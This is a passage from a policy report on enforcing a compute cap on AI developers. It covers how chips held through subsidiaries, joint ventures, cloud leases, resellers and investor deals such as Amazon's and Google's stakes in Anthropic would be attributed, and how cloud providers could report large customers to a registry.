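SB 53's definition of an affiliate sets no ownership percentage. A 30% owner that can direct the company is an affiliate, and a passive 49% owner probably is not. The status of a joint venture is less clear when two companies each own half and neither can act without the other. Such questions rarely matter under SB 53, because the leading developers' own revenue exceeds $500 million. Under a compute cap, they could decide whether hundreds of thousands of chips count, so companies would have good reason to litigate them.

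### Counting a group's chips in full or pro rata

The choice of rule can move a company from one side of a cap to the other. Imagine a parent with 900,000 H100e of its own and stakes in five other companies. It owns all of a subsidiary and half of a joint venture, which in turn owns half of a smaller company. It also has a passive 49% stake in a cloud company, and 30% of a research company whose board it appoints. The table shows what would count against the parent, in thousands of H100e:

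| Company | Capacity | 50% rule, in full | 25% rule, in full | Pro rata | Control test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 900 | 900 | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| Subsidiary (100%) | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Joint venture (50%) | 300 | 300 | 300 | 150 | 0 or 300 |
| Joint venture's half-owned company (25% indirectly) | 200 | 200 | 200 | 50 | 0 or 200 |
| Cloud company (49%, passive) | 300 | 0 | 300 | 147 | 0 |
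| Research company (30%, with control) | 100 | 0 | 100 | 30 | 100 |
| Total | 2,000 | 1,600 | 2,000 | 1,477 | 1,200 to 1,700 |

With a cap of 1.5 million H100e, the parent is over the limit under the 50% rule and just below it under pro rata attribution. Under the control test, whether it is over depends on who controls the joint venture and the company below it. The 25% column includes all the chips of every company that counts under the EU's method of multiplying ownership stakes.

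Pro rata attribution has no threshold that a parent could avoid by selling a small stake. Selling 1% of the joint venture would lower the parent's total by 4,000 H100e, 3,000 from the joint venture and 1,000 from the company it half owns. Under the 50% rule, the same sale would remove all 500,000 H100e of the two companies. If the regulator applied pro rata attribution to every shareholder, the shares would add up to the actual number of chips. Under the 50% rule, both partners in an equal joint venture have all 300,000 of its H100e counted against them. They would do better to each build their own data center of 150,000 H100e, even if one large site were cheaper.

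The difficulty is that a shareholder with 51% of a company can usually direct all of its chips. By selling 49% to passive investors, a developer could almost halve its count under pro rata attribution and still run the same workloads. Adding more levels would lower the count further. If a parent owns 51% of a company, which owns 51% of a second, which owns 51% of a third, the parent's share of the third is:

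0.51 × 0.51 × 0.51 ≈ 13.3%

A data center with 100,000 H100e at the bottom of this chain would add only about 13,300 to the parent's total, compared with all 100,000 under the 50% rule.

But a developer could avoid the 50% rule by holding 49% of ten companies with 100,000 H100e each and managing all of them by contract. The 50% rule would count none of these chips, while pro rata attribution would count 490,000 and a control test would count all one million. Developers that wanted to evade a cap would probably choose this kind of structure, since a management contract can provide most of what a majority stake does.

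Treasury's practice of adding up different owners' stakes does not suit a compute cap well either. Under sanctions law, the only question is whether a company is off limits, so it makes no difference which listed party owns which part. A cap counts each actor's compute separately. If two unrelated companies each own 25% of a data center, their combined 50% does not show whose total should include its compute. Adding stakes makes sense for subsidiaries of one parent, or for investors who have agreed to act together.

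If a cap is meant to limit how much compute a developer can use, the best starting point is probably to count all of a company's chips toward any group that owns at least half of the company or controls it by other means. In the example, the parent's total would then be 1.7 million H100e. Whether to count passive minority stakes, such as those that cloud companies hold in AI developers, is a separate choice. Counting the 49% stake pro rata would raise the total to about 1.85 million, although the parent could not run workloads on the extra chips.

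## Know-your-customer checks by cloud providers

An ownership register can show which companies belong to one group, but not how many chips they rent. Cloud providers know this because they bill for the rentals. Several proposals would therefore have providers check large customers much as banks do. Under know-your-customer (KYC) rules, a bank must establish who a customer is, identify its beneficial owners, monitor the account and report suspicious activity to the government.

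### The 2023 proposal

Egan and Heim (2023) proposed an early, detailed version of know-your-customer checks for AI in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. At the time, American cloud companies were not required to verify who was renting their advanced chips.

The checks would apply to customers whose compute use reached a set number of operations. Egan and Heim suggested starting at roughly the amount used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, two leading models of 2023. Training GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million, so the checks would have covered only a handful of customers. The government would review the threshold regularly and could lower it as algorithms improved.

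A provider would keep a running total of each customer's compute, based on the chip-hours it billed. Egan and Heim suggest warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold, so that the provider can begin its checks in time. If a customer reached 100% without completing them, the provider would cut off access. Egan and Heim expect few customers to come near the threshold, because most use far less compute than a leading developer. Customers large enough to approach it also tend to negotiate with a sales team first, so the provider would often know from the start that the threshold applied.

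For each customer above the threshold, the provider would record:

- the company's name, legal form, registered address, tax number, directors and board members
- the names, birth dates, nationalities, home addresses and ID numbers of its key personnel and beneficial owners
- the general purpose of the computing and, where relevant, any companies to which the customer sublets capacity
- later changes, such as an order much larger than the stated project needs

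The provider would check these details against government registries. It would report a customer to the government only if the customer fitted a high-risk profile. Warning signs would include appearing on a sanctions list, having strong links to a country of concern, having unclear funding, or requesting far more compute than the current leading models required.

A holdings cap would require reports on more than high-risk customers. An American developer with transparent finances might never fit a high-risk profile, so the regulator might receive no reports on some of the largest fleets. Because a cap limits capacity, the provider would also have to report how many chips the customer rents at a given time, instead of a running total of operations. It can get that number from the same bill.

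### What providers can see without reading customers' data

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, used interviews with cloud companies and their privacy policies to establish what providers already know about a customer's work:

| Type of information | Examples | Do providers collect it? | Can a customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | type and number of chips, hours of use | yes | hardly at all |
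| Cluster | power use, traffic between servers | generally | yes, but the work probably runs less efficiently |
| Server | how busy the chips and their memory are | some do | yes, but the work probably runs less efficiently |
| Workload | code, training data, model settings | no | not applicable |

A provider can use billing data to estimate how many operations a customer could have performed. Measurements inside the cluster give a closer figure and can also suggest what the customer was doing. In 2024, a large training run typically kept tens of thousands of chips busy at a fairly constant rate, with regular traffic between them and little contact with the outside internet.

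Software can learn to recognize such patterns. Classifiers trained on records from an MIT computing cluster distinguished AI workloads across ten model designs with 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues caution that researchers ran most of the workloads in such studies themselves, on only a few kinds of hardware. Even a 5% error rate may be too high if a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. Reinforcement learning has probably made the task harder since then, because models now spend much of their training generating answers, as they do when serving users.

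Enforcing a cap on all the capacity a developer holds requires only billing data, but rules that exempt some uses or limit only research compute require evidence about how the compute is used, which is harder to collect and easier to disguise.

### Four American attempts

In January 2021, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which directed the Commerce Department to make cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers, so that hackers could not rent American servers under false names. In 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which called for cloud companies to also report foreign customers who trained an AI model with more than 10^26 operations.

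The U.S. Department of Commerce tried to implement both orders with one regulation, the *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024). It would have required providers of "infrastructure as a service", meaning raw computing capacity for rent, to verify the identity of every foreign customer and its beneficial owners, and to report large training runs by foreign customers. The duty to identify customers would also have covered the providers' foreign resellers, according to *Proposed Requirements to Mitigate Risks Posed by Malicious Use*. Commerce could have ordered a provider to restrict an account or cut off a whole country, but only in response to a pattern of malicious cyber activity.

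A regulator would have learned nothing about OpenAI or Anthropic from these identity checks, because they did not apply to American customers. The emergency powers behind the rule cover only dealings with foreigners. Biden's order relied on a different law for American developers, which lets the government demand information from companies. Heim and colleagues found no clear mechanism for checking the companies' answers. A domestic cap would probably need a new statute.

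SB 1047, a bill that California's legislature passed in 2024, covered American and foreign customers alike. It would have applied to anyone operating a computing cluster with a peak speed of at least 10^20 operations per second, or about 101,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic. The operator would have had duties whenever a customer used enough compute to train a model that the bill covered, which meant more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. It would have had to record the customer's identity, purpose and means of payment, assess whether the customer intended to train such a model, and be able to shut down the customer's work. It would also have had to keep the records for seven years and give them to the state attorney general on request.

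Operators of smaller clusters would have had no such duty, although 50,000 H100s can perform 10^26 operations in 78 days. The bill also did not require anyone to add up what one customer rented from different operators.

None of these four measures requires a cloud company to identify its large customers today. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, and the legislature left the cluster clause out of SB 53 a year later. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The 2021 order still appears to be in force, but it doesn't bind providers until Commerce issues a regulation, and Commerce does not appear to have finalized its 2024 proposal as of December 2026. The closest duty in force is in the remote access rule of November 2026, which requires data centers to check whether their customers have Chinese owners.

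### Three leases and no warning

Suppose the law caps the compute a developer may use at 1.5 million H100e, and providers must alert the regulator when a customer reaches 50% or 80% of the cap. A developer rents 600,000 H100e from each of three providers:

3 × 600,000 = 1,800,000 H100e, or 120% of the cap

The first alert is due at 750,000 H100e. Each provider sees a customer at 40% of the cap, so it has nothing to report. A threshold measured in operations fails in the same way. If the threshold is 10^26 operations, the developer can reach 40% of it at each provider by renting about 4,300 H100s there for a year at 30% utilization.

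A developer may rent from several cloud providers without trying to hide anything. Anthropic rents chips from Amazon, Google and SpaceX, and it may have to use several suppliers because it is growing so fast.

Heim and colleagues thought it would be difficult to split a large training run across providers to avoid a threshold, because each generation of models had needed about ten times as much training compute as the one before. If regulators set the threshold just above current models, a developer would need more than ten providers to keep the next model below it at each one. But most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations, so a developer might now exceed such a threshold only slightly and need just two or three providers. A holdings cap is even easier to avoid by splitting, because much research can be done at sites that are not connected.

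To catch the three leases, the regulator needs to receive all of them in one place and recognize that they belong together. Suppose the developer signs with the first two providers under different trading names, and a wholly owned subsidiary signs with the third:

| What the regulator has | Largest total it sees for one customer | Share of the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts from separate providers | none | none |
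| One registry of leases, under the names on the contracts | 600,000 H100e | 40% |
| The same registry, with one identifier per company | 1.2 million H100e | 80% |
| The same registry and identifiers, with affiliates added together | 1.8 million H100e | 120% |

### A central registry of rented compute

Egan and Heim suggest that providers could try to find such customers by sharing information, but point out that US antitrust law may restrict what competitors can share. They recommend that the government publish guidance, and mention private set intersection, a cryptographic technique that lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the others. Even then, the companies would have to add up the amounts and discover that the third provider's customer was a subsidiary. If each provider reports to the government instead, competitors do not have to share customer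 information with one another.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more intrusive system as part of a plan for pausing large training runs worldwide. Cloud companies would log all access and patterns of use under verified identities, and regulators would inspect the logs. For a holdings cap, each entry could be much simpler: the provider, the customer, the number and type of chips, and the dates of the lease.

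A tax number could identify customers within one country. For leases across borders, the regulator could use the legal entity identifier, a 20-character code that financial regulators already use to identify companies. Many of the public records for these codes also name the company's parents. Developers could declare their affiliates to the regulator, so providers would not have to work out which customers were affiliates. The regulator would check the declarations and apply the same ownership and control tests to everyone.

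Providers would also have to tell the regulator about leases well below 50% of the cap. If they reported every customer renting at least 1% of the cap, or 15,000 H100e, a developer would have to rent from more than 100 providers to exceed the cap without appearing in the registry. Renting 15,000 H100s for a year costs roughly $200 million to $400 million at $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour, so few customers would be large enough to report.

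A use test gives some cloud providers a reason to report accurately. Capacity that a provider rents out does not count toward its own total, but the regulator could allow the deduction only if the provider named the tenant. The tenant would also file a report. If the provider reported a lease of 600,000 H100e and the tenant reported 400,000, the regulator would know where to investigate. The incentive works less well for a provider far below its cap, which gains nothing from the deduction.

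### Confidentiality and cost

Cloud companies promise not to look at their customers' data, and some offer services designed to make it impossible. A registry could use billing data without breaking those promises, but the size and timing of a lease can be commercially sensitive too. A rival that learned of a new lease for 300,000 chips might infer that a large model was coming. The regulator could keep the entries secret and answer only yes or no when a provider asked whether a prospective customer had room under its cap. The provider would still learn something about the customer's other leases from a "no".

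European privacy law protects people much more than companies, so it would restrict sending a beneficial owner's home address to Washington more than sending a chip count. Heim and colleagues note that the EU's highest court has struck down two agreements on data transfers to the United States. A registry for a cap could leave out most personal details, since its purpose is to link companies with one another.

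Customer checks can become expensive, as they have in banking. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion complying with financial crime rules in 2022. But banks have to check vast numbers of customers, while a compute registry would need to check only the largest. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal was criticized partly because it covered all foreign customers, however small.

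The early history of bank reporting also shows the risk of weak enforcement. From 1972 to 1985, US regulators did not enforce the duty to report large transactions, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985. Some customers then began splitting their transactions to stay below the $10,000 reporting threshold, which is called structuring, and Congress made it a crime. A compute law would have less need for such an offense if it added all of a developer's leases together, because splitting them would not change the total.

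Penalties would have to be large. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite the US Treasury's $1.3 billion fine against TD Bank in 2024 for failures in its customer checks. At the same rental prices, each lease of 600,000 H100e in the example costs about $8 billion to $16 billion a year, so a provider might treat a fine of that size as a cost of doing business. The threat of losing access to new chips would probably deter it more.

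### Resellers between provider and user

A provider may know only the company that signed its contract. Suppose it rents 100,000 H100e to a reseller, which rents 70,000 to a developer and 20,000 to smaller customers and leaves 10,000 idle. If the provider and the reseller both report their leases without linking them, the registry will show 190,000 H100e under lease, although only 100,000 exist.

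The reseller's entries therefore have to refer to the original lease. The registry can then count 70,000 H100e against the developer, 20,000 against the smaller customers and the idle 10,000 against the reseller.

If the reseller refuses to name its customers, the regulator could count all 100,000 against it. But this would hardly matter, because 100,000 is far below a cap of 1.5 million. A stronger rule would forbid providers from supplying resellers that do not report.

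A developer could still rent 14,000 H100e from each of many resellers, just below the reporting limit. If the resellers all used the same cloud provider, that provider might detect the arrangement from its network data. As Heim and colleagues explain, servers that exchange data are probably working on the same task, even when the provider cannot tell what the task is. This evidence would be weaker for independent experiments, because their servers need to exchange little data. The regulator would then have to rely on the developer's own reports and on audits of its payments.

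### Foreign providers and in-house chips

A provider in another country might refuse to report. Strict checks in one country could also push customers toward providers elsewhere, as Egan and Heim acknowledge. These problems would weaken a scheme that relies only on providers more than they would weaken a cap that binds the developer. An American developer could remain liable for every chip it rented abroad, and would have trouble hiding billions of dollars in rent from an auditor. A developer based abroad could avoid both the provider checks and the cap.

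Heim and colleagues suggest that the United States and its allies supply advanced chips only to countries that adopt similar checks. The Bureau of Industry and Security already makes a limited threat of this kind in the remote access rule. It announced that it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion of the rule and might respond with import restrictions or new license requirements for chips. Such pressure works only while those countries depend on American technology.

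Chips that a developer owns present a different difficulty, because no independent provider reports on them. Google and Meta would be reporting on themselves. Heim and colleagues propose whistleblower schemes and direct inspections for such companies. Al Ramiah and colleagues would also register every advanced chip when it is made and record each later transfer. The regulator could then start from chipmakers' sales records and calculate:

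developer's total = chips owned + chips rented from others − chips rented to others

With both registries, moving chips from a rented data center to an owned one would not change a developer's total. The ownership data would also help the regulator find unreported leases. If a cloud company owned 800,000 H100e but reported only 500,000 as rented out or used internally, it would have to account for the other 300,000.

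A cloud company's reports are also a weaker independent check when it has a financial stake in the customer. Heim and colleagues warn that the two companies may have unusually strong reasons to submit false reports together, since both gain if the customer's AI advances quickly. They give Microsoft's ties to OpenAI and Amazon's to Anthropic as examples.

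## Cloud companies and chipmakers that invest in AI developers

Amazon and Google together owned 28% of Anthropic when it listed on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. Both also rent it chips, sell its models to their cloud customers and offer rival models of their own. Microsoft has similar ties to OpenAI. These investments are compute-for-equity deals, in which a supplier of chips or cloud capacity receives shares in the developer that uses them, or invests money that the developer then spends with the supplier. A holdings cap needs a rule on whether the developer's compute also counts as the investor's.

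### The terms of the deals

The Anthropic figures below come from its final prospectus, as reported by Lichtenberg (2026) in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*. The Microsoft figures come mainly from Microsoft's announcement of OpenAI's recapitalization (Microsoft (2025)). The Nvidia and AMD terms come from announcements by those companies and OpenAI.

| Investor or supplier, and developer | Latest known stake | Form of payment | Compute commitment | Votes and board |
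|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, OpenAI | about 27% in October 2025, probably less now | cash and, reportedly, cloud credits | $250 billion of additional Azure services | the OpenAI Foundation appoints the board |
| Amazon, Anthropic | 14.6%, or 23.6% if all its notes convert | mostly convertible notes | at least $110 billion by April 2036 | shares have no vote |
| Google, Anthropic | 13.4% | notes and shares | at least $121.3 billion by July 2033 | shares have no vote |
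| Nvidia, OpenAI | about 3.5% | $30 billion investment | 5 gigawatts of Nvidia systems | no known board seat |
| AMD, OpenAI | none; OpenAI may receive AMD shares instead | share warrant | 6 gigawatts of AMD chips | no known board seat |

None of these suppliers now has an exclusive right to provide the developer's compute. Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider until January 2025, when it exchanged exclusivity for a right of first refusal on new capacity. It gave up that right too in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation.

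The two companies renegotiated again in April 2026. OpenAI can now sell all its products through any cloud provider, and Microsoft's license to OpenAI's models and products runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive (Microsoft, 2026). According to Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026), OpenAI still pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue, but only until 2030 and up to a fixed total.

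Microsoft's current stake is uncertain. Pritchard (2026), in *Who Owns ChatGPT?*, still gives 27%, with 26% for the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that appoints the board. But OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it had raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, including the new money. If Microsoft bought none of the new shares, its stake fell to:

27% × (1 − 122 ÷ 852) ≈ 23%

*OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026) reports that OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June. Because the filing is confidential, there is no public prospectus to confirm the figure.

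Anthropic's ownership is better documented but no simpler. *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) calculates that Amazon's remaining convertible notes (loans that it can exchange for shares), with a face value of $6.2 billion, could become 1.84 billion shares. Only 293 million of those shares were issued at the listing, because a contract limits Amazon's ownership to 12%. The rest can be issued at the end of any quarter in which there is room under the limit. Amazon could have waived the limit but chose not to. The 12% and the table's 14.6% presumably use different share counts, since Amazon's 1.94 billion shares are 12% of about 16.1 billion shares, but Anthropic had 13.2 billion outstanding.

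Google has a similar arrangement. *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Google agreed to buy $10 billion of shares at the listing, with provision for a smaller purchase and a note for the remainder if the full amount would take it past an ownership threshold. Both investors therefore already have contracts that let them put in more money while keeping their shareholdings below a set percentage.

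### How the money comes back

Suppose a cloud company pays $10 billion for new shares in a developer, which spends the whole sum on that company's cloud. The cloud company has its cash back, reports $10 billion of revenue and owns the shares. If it spent $6 billion to provide the capacity, it has in effect bought the shares with computing that cost it $6 billion.

In the actual deals, the developers' purchases are much larger than the investments. Google has invested about $33 billion in Anthropic and Amazon about $18 billion. Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments are nearly four times Google's investment and six times Amazon's, and it owes these amounts "regardless of actual usage". OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion of revenue in the third quarter of 2026 alone (Bishop 2026, *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*), compared with the roughly $13 billion that Microsoft had committed to invest in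 OpenAI over several years. The developers therefore have to get most of their money for compute from customers and other investors.

Some of the funding depends on how fast the developer's fleet or business grows. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion to revenue targets. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, cites Amazon's quarterly report as showing that Amazon has offered a credit facility that opens as it delivers compute. Under such an arrangement, the supplier lends more as the developer installs more of the supplier's chips.

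Broadcom finances chips that Anthropic uses without providing cash. An Anthropic subsidiary leases equipment from Broadcom and can pay up to $42 billion of the rent with notes, which are promises to pay later. The notes carry 9% interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt each quarter, so $1 billion of rent paid this way would grow to about $1.3 billion in three years. Because Broadcom is acting as a lender, a financial-interest test that counted only shares would miss nearly all of its $42 billion exposure.

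Seven suppliers also bought $26 billion of Anthropic's shares when it listed. Google and Nvidia paid $10 billion each, AMD $2.5 billion, Broadcom, Micron and Microsoft $1 billion each, and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC $500 million. Nvidia's purchase came to only 0.9% of the company.

Anthropic says in its registration statement that it runs the resulting mixture of chips "as a single, fungible pool" (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts*). If Anthropic can move work freely between Amazon's chips and Google's, neither supplier decides what the fleet does, but either could slow the fleet's growth. Anthropic warns investors that the cloud companies may prioritize their own needs or those of other customers, including Anthropic's competitors in which they have invested.

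### AMD's warrant

In October 2025 AMD gave OpenAI a warrant, which is a right to buy shares at a fixed price, for up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each. OpenAI earns the warrant in stages as it takes delivery of chips. The first stage requires one gigawatt of chips and the last requires six. OpenAI must also meet technical and commercial milestones, and AMD's share price has to reach a series of targets that end at $600.

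At $600 a share, the full package would be worth $96 billion, or an average of $16 billion per gigawatt. It therefore works like a volume discount that AMD pays in shares, and gives OpenAI a reason to keep buying. At the efficiency of Nvidia's GB200 chips, six gigawatts would support about 7.3 million H100e, nearly five times a cap of 1.5 million. Under that cap, OpenAI would probably miss out on most of the shares as well as the chips.

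The warrant makes OpenAI a part-owner of its supplier. AMD had about 1.63 billion shares when it signed the deal, so 160 million new ones would give OpenAI:

160 ÷ (1,630 + 160) ≈ 8.9%

A 5% financial-interest test would therefore count AMD's chips against OpenAI, though the number would be small because AMD sells nearly all the chips it makes. The test would not count OpenAI's chips against AMD, because AMD gets no OpenAI shares in this deal.

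Nvidia originally planned for shares to move in the other direction, from OpenAI to Nvidia. In September 2025 it signed a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages, as OpenAI installed at least ten gigawatts of Nvidia systems. The companies never completed that deal, and Nvidia instead put $30 billion into OpenAI's 2026 funding round. AMD's later agreement with Anthropic looks more like Nvidia's plan than like AMD's own deal with OpenAI, because AMD committed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock as part of a hardware supply agreement.

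### Applying the cut-offs

The table below applies three ownership thresholds and a control test to the investors' actual stakes. It shows how much compute, in millions of H100e, each investor would have added to its total at the end of 2025 if the regulator had counted all of the developer's compute.

| Investor and developer | Stake | 50% | 25% | 10% | Control test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft in OpenAI | 27%, or about 23% | 0 | 1.74 or 0 | 1.74 | 0 |
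| Amazon in Anthropic | 14.6%, or 23.6% with notes | 0 | 0 | 1.19 | 0 |
| Google in Anthropic | 13.4% | 0 | 0 | 1.19 | 0 |
| Amazon in OpenAI | up to 5.9% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Nvidia in OpenAI | about 3.5% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

None of these investors reaches the 50% threshold used in sanctions law. At 25%, only Microsoft's status is in doubt, and it depends on whether the company bought shares in OpenAI's latest round. A developer could bring an investor's stake below the threshold by selling new shares to others.

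With a 10% cut-off, the result depends on how the regulator counts shares. Anthropic had 13.2 billion shares outstanding after the listing but could issue up to 18.1 billion, counting employees' stock options and Amazon's notes. Google owns 13.4% of the smaller number and 9.8% of the larger. Amazon's stake ranges from 14.6% of the shares outstanding to 23.6% if only its own notes convert. The cap would need to specify which share count to use, and it should probably treat convertible notes as shares. Otherwise an investor could keep 9.9% in shares and hold the rest as notes.

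No investor meets the control test. OpenAI's foundation appoints the company's directors and has no data centers of its own. At Anthropic, a company owned by the seven co-founders has 50.1% of the votes on general matters, while a trust with no financial interest elects most of the board, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the documents as leaving the founders largely in charge, because they and the employees together can overrule the trust. On either reading, Amazon and Google do not control Anthropic.

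Under an ownership test, adding a developer's whole fleet to an investor's total would also count twice any chips the developer rents from that investor. Amazon's total would already include the 500,000 to 700,000 H100e that Anthropic probably used at two Amazon campuses at the end of 2025. Attributing Anthropic's fleet of 1.19 million H100e to Amazon should therefore add only the remaining half or so. Under a use test, Amazon's total would exclude chips it rents out, so the attribution would add the whole fleet.

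### Two rivals in one developer

Amazon and Google compete in cloud computing, chips and AI models, but a 10% rule would count Anthropic's compute three times, against Amazon, Google and Anthropic itself.

Google owned an estimated 4.98 million H100e at the end of 2025, so it would just fit under a cap of 5 million that counted chips by ownership. If the regulator also counted the chips that Anthropic used at Amazon's two campuses toward Google's total, Google would exceed the cap by 480,000 to 680,000 H100e. It would have to give up some of its own chips, or some of its Anthropic shares, because of chips that sit in a competitor's data centers and that it cannot use or switch off.

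Pro rata attribution reduces the problem. Google's 13.4% share of those chips is 67,000 to 94,000 H100e, which would still put it slightly over the cap in this example, but it could stay under it by delaying one modest order.

The regulator could instead count the compute against only the largest investor. Amazon holds about 162 million more shares than Google, worth $13 billion at the listing price. If Amazon sold that many on the market, the entire 1.19 million H100e could count against Google instead, even though Google had done nothing.

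A rule that grouped companies through any shareholding would put most of the American AI industry under a single cap, because the investments overlap. Microsoft and Nvidia each own shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic. Amazon agreed in February 2026 to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, according to index.vn, while expanding OpenAI's contract with its cloud business.

### What the competition authorities decided

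Competition law has a longer record of judging whether an investor influences a company without owning a majority of it. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can review a deal once an investor gains "material influence" over a company's policy. Under its guidance, the CMA presumes such influence above 25% of the votes and may also examine stakes of 15% or more, and occasionally smaller ones. De facto control is a higher level of influence, where the investor sets the company's policy in practice without holding a majority of the votes.

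The CMA began looking at Microsoft and OpenAI in December 2023, shortly after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and, within days, reinstated him. It found that Microsoft had gained material influence in 2019, when it made its first investment, of $1 billion. British law allows a new review if an investor moves to a higher level of control, so the CMA asked whether Microsoft had since acquired de facto control.

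In March 2025 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided that Microsoft had a high level of material influence over OpenAI but had not gained control of it. The CMA pointed to recent changes that had made OpenAI less dependent on Microsoft for compute. It thus treated the supply of compute as a possible source of control, separate from shares and votes. Microsoft has since lost its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's compute and its exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models, so its influence is probably weaker now than it was then.

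The CMA decided the two Anthropic cases on different grounds. In November 2024 it concluded that Google had not acquired material influence, after looking at Google's nonvoting shares and its role in supplying compute and distributing Anthropic's models. It had closed the Amazon case that September because Anthropic's British revenue did not exceed £70 million and the two companies together did not reach the market-share threshold. The CMA therefore did not have to decide whether Amazon had influence, and the decision is not evidence that it lacked any.

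A cap that used the CMA's standard would have counted OpenAI's compute against Microsoft in 2025 but not Anthropic's against Google. That seems to reflect the relationships better than a 10% rule would, because the standard takes account of contracts and dependence as well as shares. But it is slow to apply. The Microsoft inquiry took 15 months, and a developer's stock of chips can multiply in that time.

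Staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published a report on the same three partnerships in January 2025, using documents the agency had ordered the companies to produce. They found that the cloud companies had obtained equity, shares of revenue and, to varying degrees, consultation rights, control rights and exclusivity. The developers had to spend a large part of the investment on the investor's cloud. The staff warned that the deals could make it harder for developers to switch suppliers, affect other companies' access to compute and talent, and give the investors sensitive technical and business information.

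The report contained no accusations of lawbreaking and no findings on which companies controlled others. Lina Khan, who opened the inquiry as the FTC's chair, said in November 2026 that the stakes in Anthropic create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators. Such conflicts can be a good reason to regulate a deal, but they don't make the investor a holder of the developer's chips.

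### Should minority investors be charged?

One reason to count minority stakes is that a company at its cap could otherwise use them to benefit from more compute. Suppose the cap were 1.5 million H100e and Microsoft had reached it. It could finance three new labs, take 24% of each and get licenses to everything they produced. If each lab reached its own cap, Microsoft would have access to the results of 6 million H100e, including its own. A 25% ownership threshold would count none of the labs' chips against Microsoft, while a 10% threshold would count all of them.

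Microsoft's agreements with OpenAI show that such licenses are realistic. Microsoft has rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, and the October 2025 agreement also gave it rights to confidential research methods until 2030 at the latest. The license matters more here than the shares, because a 24% stake alone entitles an investor to dividends but not to the models, which a licensee can get without owning any shares. A cap meant to stop companies from pooling research could therefore include a test of who has rights to the results, which a financial-interest test does not measure.

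Microsoft and OpenAI anticipated a related problem in their 2025 agreement. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to build artificial general intelligence before OpenAI had declared that it existed, Microsoft's models would be subject to compute thresholds. The companies set these thresholds well above the size of the systems then used to train leading models.

The main objection to a 10% rule is that a passive investor cannot control its own total. Amazon has no vote at Anthropic, but the rule would use up more of Amazon's allowance each time Anthropic rented another data center, whoever owned it. Amazon could comply only by cutting its own computing capacity or selling shares. If it had known this beforehand, it might have invested less. Amazon and Google had put about $41 billion into Anthropic before the listing, equal to 29% of the $141 billion that Mowshowitz says the company had raised.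 Investors without data centers could replace some of that money, since counting Anthropic's compute against their allowances would not hurt them, but few of them can also supply a million chips.

A low ownership threshold would also cover investors that have nothing to do with AI policy. The largest index-fund managers each hold roughly 6% to 9% of Microsoft, Amazon and Google's parent, Alphabet. Under a 5% threshold, each manager would be held responsible for the compute of all three companies.

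These drawbacks seem too great to justify counting chips on the basis of shares alone. A 10% stake would work better as a trigger for disclosure. Any chip or cloud company that reached it, counting notes as shares, would have to show the regulator its contracts with the developer. The regulator would add the developer's compute to the investor's total only if the investor could appoint most of the board, block purchases of compute from other suppliers, or direct how the chips were used. The regulator could also count together the chips of companies that had agreed to share research. Like most tests, these would miss an informal understanding between an investor and a developer.

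Public filings are not enough for such a check. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus of November 10 with its partners' filings for the year and identified 18 relationships. The two sides named each other in only four. The web infrastructure company Akamai disclosed a commitment from Anthropic of about $11.6 billion, but Anthropic's prospectus did not mention Akamai. Anthropic also blacked out parts of the contracts it published, including the price of each group of chips and the amounts of capacity that unlock Amazon's funding.

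## Leased data centers and special-purpose vehicles

Investors can also finance a developer's compute without buying shares in the developer. They set up a special-purpose vehicle (SPV) that borrows money, buys a data center or its chips, and leases them to the developer, whose rent repays the lenders. The developer has sole use of the site, but its accounts may show only a few years of rent. Investment funds generally report a stake in an SPV at market value and do not list the SPV's buildings as their own. The data center may therefore appear as property only in the SPV's accounts, which outsiders may never see.

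Companies used SPVs to keep property and debt out of their accounts long before AI, and accounting standards now limit the practice. A compute cap could use the standards on leases and on consolidation (when one company must include another in its accounts) to attribute capacity. Companies already apply these standards, and auditors check the results.

### Hyperion, Colossus 2 and Project Rainier

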